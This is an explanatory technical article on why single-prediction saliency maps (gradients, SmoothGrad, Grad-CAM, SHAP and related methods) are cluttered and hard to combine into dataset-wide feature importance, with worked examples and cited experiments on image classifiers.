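# Why saliency maps of single predictions are cluttered and hard to combine into dataset-wide importance

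## What do saliency methods compute, and what is dataset-wide importance?

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image that a neural network has classified. Each pixel's colour shows its attribution, a number that measures how much that pixel influenced the network's prediction for that image. In a table, each column of a row (such as a patient's age) gets an attribution for the prediction about that row. Researchers built these methods because a modern network contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them which parts of an input mattered. For example, a doctor using a network to detect malaria in blood smears would want to know whether it responds to the parasite or to a flaw in the staining.

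Saliency maps present two problems for users. The maps are often cluttered, with high attributions scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant, such as the sky behind a bird. Each map also covers only one prediction, but users often want to know which inputs matter across a whole dataset, and averaging many maps does not reliably show this. How serious each problem is depends on exactly what the attributions measure.

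### From pixels to a class score

For attribution, a network is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score for a class. A row of a table might contain a dozen numbers, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528, three per pixel. A network that distinguishes many classes returns a score for each, and each attribution concerns one of these scores, usually the one for the class that the network chose.

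Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods commonly use the raw score before that step. The reason, given by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen.

### The input gradient

The simplest attribution is the slope of the score with respect to each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ plainly says how much input $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score at $x_0$:

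$$w_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}, \qquad M_i = |w_i|.$$

The saliency map $M$ shows the size of the derivative at each pixel. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses.

A large $M_i$ means that a tiny change in pixel $i$ would change the score a lot. We expect such pixels to lie on the object because of how networks behave, but the definition doesn't require it. Simonyan and colleagues found some evidence for this expectation when they turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With five guesses allowed, their entry missed the object in 46.4% of cases, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner's, their network had not been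 trained on object locations, so the gradients evidently carried information about where objects were. However, a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a separate colour-based segmentation step to fill in the rest.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. These networks process an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of small grids, called activation maps or channels, and each grid records where in the image a learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to best balance detecting whole object parts with preserving their locations.

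Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. The method first takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the activation maps with these weights and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

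$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Suppose the layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. Channel 1 has an activation of 4 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere, and its gradients average 0.5. Channel 2 has an activation of 2 in the bottom-right cell and zeros elsewhere, and its gradients average −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so the map highlights only the top-left quarter of the image.

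Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and found that keeping the values made the maps worse at locating objects. In the networks they used, $L$ was a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image by interpolation (upsampling), which makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs, so we can't learn anything about the network from their smoothness.

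### SHAP

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides a prediction among the input features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

The rule needs to know what the network would predict if it had only some of the features. A value function $v(S)$ supplies this for every subset $S$ of the features. A network cannot run with blanks in its input, so something has to stand in for the absent features, and these stand-in values are the background, or baseline. With a single background input $x'$, the value function is

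$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}),$$

meaning that the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others take theirs from $x'$. In practice, software often averages this over many background examples.

Now reveal the features one at a time in some order, and note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The SHAP value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. Written as a sum over subsets, with $d$ features in all:

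$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The SHAP values of one prediction add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the background prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that only one way of dividing the prediction among the features has this property and two others. The other two require that missing features get zero and that a feature's value not fall when its contribution grows.

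That uniqueness holds only for a given value function $v$, and there is more than one reasonable choice. Lundberg and Lee defined $v$ as the expected prediction given the known features, so that the stand-ins for the unknown features would be values that plausibly occur with the known ones. They then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent. When features are correlated, the two versions give different results. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general. Independent stand-ins are suited to explaining how the model computes its output, while realistic ones are suited to studying the data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

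SHAP also takes a lot of computation, since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, so practitioners approximate it for images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026), which compared explanations of malaria classifiers, used a common approximation. It draws a background image, moves in a straight line from it to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. It then averages the result over many backgrounds.

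### One function, two correct answers

A function of two inputs is enough to make the gradient and SHAP disagree. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$$

at the point $(1, 1)$, where $f = 3$, with the background $(0, 0)$, where $f = 0$.

The derivatives are $2 + x_2$ and $x_1$, so the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(3, 1)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising $x_2$ by the same amount raises it by 0.1.

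SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and $x_2$ then raises it to 3. If $x_2$ comes first, the output stays at 0 because $f(0, 1) = 0$, and $x_1$ then raises it to 3. The average is $(2 + 3)/2 = 2.5$ for $x_1$ and $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ for $x_2$. These SHAP values add up to 3, as they should.

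Both answers are correct. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the current inputs, while SHAP measures how the inputs together moved the output from its background value to its current one. They differ only because of the product $x_1x_2$, which contributes 1 to the output and needs both inputs. SHAP splits that 1 evenly between the inputs. The gradient counts it in full for each, because a small change to either one changes the product.

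SHAP values also depend on the background. If the background is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, $x_2$ already has its background value, so the SHAP values become $(3, 0)$. The gradient stays at $(3, 1)$.

Saliency methods also disagree on real networks. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, computed several kinds of map for ten images of a handwritten zero. Where the network was most confident, the gradient map was almost blank, while the SHAP map was diffuse. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement may be estimation error, but the methods disagree in the two-input example without any estimation error, so better computation would not make them converge.

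### Three meanings of dataset-wide importance

The explanations described so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. Dataset-wide importance, also called global importance, is a score for how much a feature or region matters across a whole dataset. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, describe dataset-level explanations as essential complements to single-image examples in ecology, where people use models to draw conclusions across places and seasons.

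The trouble is that "matters" has at least three meanings here, and people slide between them easily.

Dataset-wide importance can mean that the model's output depends on the feature. Raskutti and colleagues give a strict version, in which a feature is irrelevant if changing it alone doesn't change $f$ for any input. This kind of importance doesn't depend on the true labels. Mean absolute SHAP, the usual way of turning SHAP values into a ranking, measures this kind of importance, and Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that it doesn't account for whether the predictions are correct.

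Dataset-wide importance can also mean that the model's accuracy depends on the feature. Permutation importance measures this by shuffling the feature's values among the examples and checking how much the prediction error grows. Another method trains a new model without the feature and compares the errors. A third, SAGE, applies the Shapley rule to the error over a dataset.

Or it can mean that the feature is associated with the label in the data, so that knowing its value alone helps to guess the label. No model need exist for this to be true. (There is a stricter kind of association too, where the feature must add something to all the others combined. Raskutti and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions this amounts to the same thing as a loss of accuracy after retraining.)

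Small examples from Raskutti and colleagues and from Ewald and colleagues show that the three can differ. In the table, "accuracy" means the best accuracy a newly trained model could achieve.

| Case | Does the output depend on the feature? | Does accuracy fall without it? | Is it associated with the label by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, when $x_2$ is an exact copy of it and both the label and the model are $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | yes | no | yes |
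| $x_1$, when two fair coins decide the label, which is 1 if exactly one shows heads, and the model has learned this rule | yes | yes | no |
| $x_2$, a noisy copy of $x_1$, when both the label and the model are just $x_1$ | no | no | yes |

The case of an exact copy is relevant to images because neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other. A network can use every pixel in a patch of fur and still lose nothing if one is removed.

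Even when importance means effect on accuracy, shuffling a feature and retraining without it can give different scores. Ewald and colleagues construct a model $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the label is unrelated to either. The model always outputs 0, and its average squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match between the two features and raises the error to 3. The permutation importance of $x_1$ is therefore 2, although a model trained without $x_1$ would do just as well.

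Such cases also arise in practice. Ewald and colleagues trained a standard random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. The shuffling and retraining methods both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six, but in different orders. Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, report a sharper difference between what a model uses and what predicts the label in the data. They trained networks to sort three-dimensional spaces into types, one of which can be identified from a single number, the determinant of a matrix. In some of the tasks, the network instead used the eigenvalue of that matrix closest to zero as a proxy. Because the determinant has the strongest possible association with the label, ranking features by association would have given the wrong idea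 of what the network does.

### Jaguar or riverbank?

Wildlife monitoring is one case where dataset-wide importance is useful. A fixed camera photographs the same background each time, and Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that species classifiers learn to exploit it (summarised in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, 2026). Such a classifier does well on new photographs from familiar sites but much worse at new sites. A conservation group about to install cameras at new sites needs to know how much its model relies on the background in general, and an explanation of a single prediction is of little use for that.

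The group could generate and inspect a heatmap for every photograph. Some would highlight the animal, some the vegetation and many both. There is no obvious way to combine these heatmaps into an estimate of how accurate the model would be without the familiar vegetation. Even a heatmap that highlights only the animal would not be conclusive. Bent and colleagues warn that a heatmap can look biologically sensible and still fail to capture what the model computed.

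Heatmaps sometimes help people find a real problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles. But they established the problem across the dataset by counting the training images, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

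Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured reliance on the background across a whole dataset without using heatmaps. Their models had to recognise individual jaguars in photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal, which should depend on the pattern of the coat. For each of 371 test photographs, they made one version with only the jaguar and another with only the background. In the background version, they used an image generator to replace the jaguar with plausible scenery, because a blank space would have kept the animal's outline, which might have helped the model identify it. They measured how well each model matched photographs of the same individual in each version, and divided the background score by the jaguar score.

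For I-JEPA, a general-purpose image model, the ratio was 1.17, meaning it identified jaguars better from pictures with the jaguar removed than from the jaguars alone. For MiewID-MSv2, which its developers trained on wildlife, the ratio was 0.52, so the background alone still produced about half the score that the coat did. Both ratios measure accuracy (the second of the three meanings) on edited pictures. They show how much identity information each model can extract from the scenery, which is not quite the same as how much it relies on the scenery when the jaguar is also visible. The ratio of 1.17 also doesn't show which cue the model used. It could be the riverbank, the light or the framing of the shot, and finding out would take a method that traces the result back to the pixels.

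## Why are gradient-based saliency maps noisy?

Plain gradient saliency maps are usually cluttered. Researchers have proposed explanations since at least 2017, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes the maps as noisy.

Noise in gradient-based saliency maps has five main possible causes, and several can affect the same map. Each has a remedy that gives cleaner maps, but these remedies change either the network or the quantity that the map shows.

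### Slopes that change between near-identical images

Ordinary training does not make the gradient of a class score vary smoothly from one image to the next. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) took a photograph, added noise too faint for a person to see, and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative for the one pixel they tracked rose and fell sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. That pixel could therefore be bright in one saliency map and dark in the next, although the two images look the same.

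A function of one variable shows how this can happen. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The second term is never larger than 0.01, so a graph of $f$ looks like the straight line $f = x$, which has a slope of 1. But the actual slope is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x),$$

which swings between −9 and 11. The ripple is low but very steep, and it completes a cycle whenever $x$ grows by about 0.006. At $x = 1$ the slope is 6.6, and at $x = 1.002$ it is −8.9.

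SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f'(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

For this function we can work out what the average approaches as $n$ grows:

$$1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x).$$

With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01, the exponent is −50 and the ripple nearly vanishes, leaving an average slope of about 1. The noise has to be wide enough to cover the ripple. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the result still swings between about −5 and 7. The method also needs many copies, because the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7. An average of 50 is typically off by about 1, and getting within about 0.1 requires 5,000 copies. The slopes must also be averaged before taking absolute values,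 because the average of their absolute values is about 6.4, not 1.

For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, far stronger than the invisible change that had revealed the fluctuations. They judged the maps by eye and called their explanation a conjecture, since the noise might help for some other reason, such as affecting some textures more than others.

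SmoothGrad is much slower than plain gradients. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) needed 47 seconds to compute SmoothGrad maps for 100 images, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain gradients.

Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, not of the model itself. In the example, raising $x$ from 1 by 0.0001 raises $f$ by about 0.0006, close to what the raw slope of 6.6 predicts, while raising $x$ by 0.1 raises $f$ by 0.096, close to what the smoothed slope of 1 predicts. Neither slope is wrong, so which one to use depends on the size of change the user cares about.

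Smoothing a saliency map doesn't necessarily focus it on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on 1,000 photographs. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, SmoothGrad cut the map's sensitivity to small changes in the image from 0.77 to 0.24. But the share of attribution that fell on the object rose only from 0.44 to 0.46, compared with 0.18 for a random map. So fluctuating gradients explain much of the instability in this network's maps, but apparently little of the attribution outside the object.

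### Gradients that lose correlation with depth

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) gave a reason to expect rougher gradients in deeper networks, although they were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not saliency maps. They built untrained networks with a single number as input and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

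The explanation comes from counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU unit along it is active, meaning that its output is above zero. In a freshly initialised network, a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Each layer therefore halves the fraction of one input's active paths that the other input shares. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

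$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in ten million for 24. (Two near-identical images share more active units than a typical pair, so their gradients stay correlated for longer.)

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow this decay. Together with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, they make the correlation fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, to about 0.1 at 100 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also devised starting weights that make a network begin as a linear function, which prevents shattering even without skip connections.

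Both remedies keep the same definition of the map but require building and training a different network, so they can't be used to explain an existing one.

It is unclear how much shattering remains after training. The theorem covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as a network learns. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still gives shattering as a reason why gradient-based attributions can be inconsistent. Shattering can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50's gradient maps are noisy despite its skip connections.

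### Background signals that pass through ReLU

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, found many background signals in every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, although they had expected the convolutional layers to remove most of them. The backward pass sends the gradient through every active ReLU unit, so if the background of a photograph activates units all the way up the network, background pixels will get nonzero gradients.

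They then tested whether those signals mattered. For 100 correctly classified images, they marked the background and switched off its activations inside the network, a few at a time and in random order. The correct class still had the highest score on average throughout, and the predicted class stayed the same for most images. They also pasted the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels into the corner of every training image and trained a new network, whose accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% without the patch. Because the patch was identical in every image, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart, but the gradient there was still not zero.

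Kim and colleagues concluded that the noise is uninformative, but I don't think their experiments establish that. The gradient measures changes in a class's score, which can change even while that class stays in the lead. The patch was identical in every training image, so training didn't teach the network to ignore changes in it. A nonzero gradient there means only that altering the patch would change the score, which might well happen even though the patch is irrelevant to the task. Six years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treated it as uncertain whether such noise reflects the model or the limits of the method.

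Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, sets a stricter condition for letting the gradient through. Write $a$ for a unit's activation and $R$ for the gradient that arrives at it from above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on whenever $a > 0$. Rectified Gradient passes it on only if

$$a \cdot R > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and a gradient of 3 arrives at two units, one with an activation of 2 and one with an activation of 0.1. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through both. Rectified Gradient passes it only through the one with the activation of 2, because the products are 6 and 0.3. At the end, the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and keeps the positive results.

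The threshold applies at every layer because multiplication during the backward pass can enlarge small background gradients before they reach the pixels. Deleting the weakest values from a finished gradient map did not give the same result.

Rectified Gradient takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass, but it requires an arbitrary threshold. Kim and colleagues set this threshold as a percentile of the products in each layer. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 gave maps that showed the insect along with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, the maps showed mainly the spots on its wings. Whether the flowers count as important therefore depends on the user's choice of threshold.

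The result is also no longer the derivative of the score. It shows the pixels behind the largest positive contributions and leaves out both evidence against the class and weak evidence spread over many units. A user may want this, but the background of such a map is clean partly because of the rule.

### Checkerboards from pooling and striding

Muzellec and colleagues found that some of the noise comes from how convolutional networks reduce the resolution of their grids. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so on the backward pass the cell with that value receives the whole gradient and the other cells receive nothing. If a gradient of 1 arrives at a window of four cells, max-pooling distributes it as 1, 0, 0, 0, while average-pooling gives each cell 0.25. Over a whole image, max-pooling produces a checkerboard of isolated spikes. Striding, where a layer moves its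 window two or more cells at a time, adds to the effect.

To measure this, researchers split gradient maps into spatial frequencies. High frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies describe broad patches. In a ResNet-50, the high-frequency part rose sharply at the max-pooling steps between blocks of layers. An untrained copy had much the same pattern, so the network hadn't learned it from the data. When the researchers replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the high frequencies became much weaker. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other causes, because it shows that removing the suspected cause reduced the noise.

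Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each network and attribution method, they tested many cut-offs on 1,280 images and kept the one with the best faithfulness score. The score is high if adding a map's top-ranked pixels to a blank image quickly raises the probability of the class, and removing them from the original quickly lowers it. On other images, filtering raised the score of plain gradients on ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.28 and added only about a tenth of a second per 100 images. A different measure of fidelity fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.39. They attribute this to that measure's bias towards high-frequency maps, which they confirmed with random maps.

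The filtered value at a pixel is roughly the effect of brightening a soft-edged blob centred there, instead of the pixel alone. SmoothGrad averages the gradient at one pixel over many versions of the image, whereas FORGrad averages over neighbouring pixels in a single version. This difference is probably why the two work well together. Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37.

The filter can't distinguish a checkerboard from fine detail that the network uses. In one example, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient untouched, so little fine detail of any kind remained. According to Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that smoothing in effect explains a substitute for the network, and they call the resulting distortion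 the "explanation gap". Muzellec and colleagues have some evidence against this concern, since their filtered gradients predicted the score of a slightly changed image nearly as well as the original gradients did. Most of what the filter removes may therefore have little effect, but single pixels could still matter in particular images.

### A different map from every training run

Retraining the same network can also change its saliency maps. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on photographs from ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as which images came together in a batch. All of them reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps of the same photograph could differ drastically. For a picture of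 a golf ball, two of the networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

They summarised the variation as a signal-to-noise ratio. At each pixel, take the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the attribution over the 30 networks. The ratio is then

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where the bars denote the overall size of each map. Below 1, the differences between networks outweigh what their maps have in common.

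| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

(LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for many altered copies of the image. The SmoothGrad row applies noise averaging to integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line from a baseline image to the actual one.)

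SHAP did worst, despite its strong theoretical justification. SmoothGrad helped only a little, as expected, since averaging over versions of an image doesn't remove differences between two networks. Grad-CAM on the last layer did best by far. Part of its lead may arise because Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, and the remaining values can't cancel out between networks. But pure noise treated this way would score about 0.7, well below Grad-CAM's 2.36, so zeroing doesn't explain the whole lead.

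In a separate comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the ratio for gradients from 0.69 to 0.83, so random choices during training also contribute. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, adding layers or ReLU units lowered the ratio, while making the layers wider raised it.

These differences need not be errors, because two equally accurate networks can recognise a dog by different features, and correct maps of them should then differ. Woerl and colleagues believe this accounts for part of the variation. To that extent, a map from a single network may explain that network well but still be poor evidence about dogs in general.

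Their remedy is to average the maps of many separately trained networks. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, which would raise SHAP on ResNet-18 from 0.39 to about 2.1. This requires training 30 networks instead of one and computing 30 maps for each image.

The averaged map shows what networks of this design typically learn from the data. This is useful to a researcher who uses the network only as a tool to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. But a hospital that uses one particular network needs to know about that network, including the quirks that the average hides.

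### Vision transformers

Most of this work concerned convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which have since become a dominant design, cut an image into square patches and combine them by attention, in which the network calculates from the image how much each patch should draw on every other patch. A standard vision transformer has no max-pooling, so FORGrad improves its saliency maps less. In Muzellec and colleagues' tests, filtering raised the score of plain gradients only from 0.09 to 0.10.

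Yet a vision transformer's gradients can be even less stable. On the measure for which ResNet-50 scored 0.77, Nishankar and colleagues found 2.69 for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. This isn't a property of transformers in general, since other designs were much closer to ResNet-50, such as PVT-v2 at 0.89. SmoothGrad brought ViT-B/16 down to 0.70 and raised the share of attribution on the object from 0.30 to 0.40, a much larger gain than on ResNet-50. Fluctuating gradients therefore seem to cause more of the clutter in ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50.

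Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, offer an explanation. Apart from a constant, each layer of a vision transformer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $L(X)$ that itself depends on the input. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{what the layer does to this input}} + \underbrace{\big(D L(X)\big)X}_{\text{how the matrix would change}}.$$

The second part can fluctuate wildly while the first stays steady. We can see this in the earlier example by writing it as $f(x) = L(x)\,x$ with $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)/x$. At $x = 1$, the slope is 6.6, of which $L$ contributes 1.008 and the second part contributes 5.6.

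DAVE drops the second part. It then has to reduce a grid pattern that comes from the patches and from attention. Wróbel and colleagues still saw this pattern in SmoothGrad maps, probably because the grid stays in the same place in every noisy copy and doesn't average out. DAVE therefore also rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, computes a map each time, and rotates the maps back before averaging. This realigns the object but not the grid, so averaging weakens the grid.

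In a test of whether the highest attribution falls in the correct region, DAVE scored 60% on ViT-B/16, compared with 58% for the best earlier method and 34% for SmoothGrad. On DeiT-III, a newer transformer, DAVE scored 66% and the best earlier method 54%.

DAVE averages over 50 altered copies of each image, so it takes far more computation than a plain gradient. It also leaves out how changing the pixels would shift attention, which is part of how the pixels affect the score. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns also contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because patterns that hardly vary between images reveal little about any one prediction.

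## Why do Grad-CAM and SHAP mark regions that do not matter?

Grad-CAM and SHAP often highlight parts of an image that had little or no effect on the prediction, for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with noisy gradients. Grad-CAM records locations coarsely, and it averages away some of the information about which locations counted. SHAP has to divide one prediction among thousands of pixels, and it does so by running the network on images in which other values replace many of the pixels. (Some surprising highlights are correct, for instance when a network uses one region to cancel noise in another.)

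### A small grid stretched over the image

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a small detail such as a bird's eye activates a cell, Grad-CAM can't show where in the block the detail was.

Interpolation then spreads the colour further. A single cell with a high value in the middle of the grid covers 2% of the image, but interpolation stretches it into a blob about 64 pixels wide that touches 8%. The map can therefore highlight the sky around a bird's head even if the network responded only to the eye.

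A cell also responds to pixels outside its own block, because every convolution combines neighbouring cells from the previous layer. So the detail that activated a cell may lie some distance from the spot that Grad-CAM colours.

### One weight for a whole activation map

Grad-CAM gives every position in an activation map the same weight, the map's average gradient, so it can mark positions that do not matter when later layers treat the positions differently. Suppose a map has four positions with activations (4, 4, 0, 0), and the later layers use only the first, so the class score is 4. Grad-CAM marks the second position as strongly as the first, even though the second does not affect the score.

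| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient of 0.25) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM (activation × gradient at that position) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks the second position as strongly as the first, although the network ignores it. HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoids this by multiplying position by position before adding up the channels:

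$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big),$$

where $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own gradient.

Averaging can also hide a region that matters. If the gradients were (1, −1, 0, 0), their average would be zero and Grad-CAM would return a blank map. HiResCAM would use the products (4, −4, 0, 0), which correctly show that one position raises the score and another lowers it.

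Draelos and Carin proved that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM's values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. This is not guaranteed with several fully connected layers. They also proved that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, DenseNet or GoogLeNet. These networks average each activation map into one number before the final layer, so every position in a map has the same gradient. Whole-map weights therefore explain none of the spill in a standard ResNet's last-layer maps, though they do matter in designs such as VGG, whose later layers have a separate weight for each position. For the standard ResNet, the main suspected cause is the coarse grid.

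To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 so that it no longer averaged its feature maps. They then showed crowd workers pairs of heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most kinds of object, the workers found the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). But HiResCAM is exact at the level of the grid for this network, so Grad-CAM achieved its greater overlap by colouring parts of the object that hadn't contributed to the prediction. Overlap with the object is therefore a poor test of an explanation, as Draelos and Carin warn.

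### A network with no access to the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom of an image, so any highlight there had to be wrong. They took a VGG-style network whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower nine rows of that grid to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the prediction. After training on ImageNet, the network still had the correct class among its five best guesses for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version.

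They then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same species, one in the upper part and one in the strip that the network couldn't use. They spliced photographs together for one set and used an image generator for the other. The channels that respond to the upper animal also respond to the lower one, so Grad-CAM gives both animals a weight that comes only from the upper one.

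Seven of the eight tested methods marked the unusable strip. The measure is the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole image. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the spliced images and 21.6% on the generated ones, while HiResCAM scored zero on both. A perfectly even map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the part of the image that mattered, but it still put visible heat where there should have been none.

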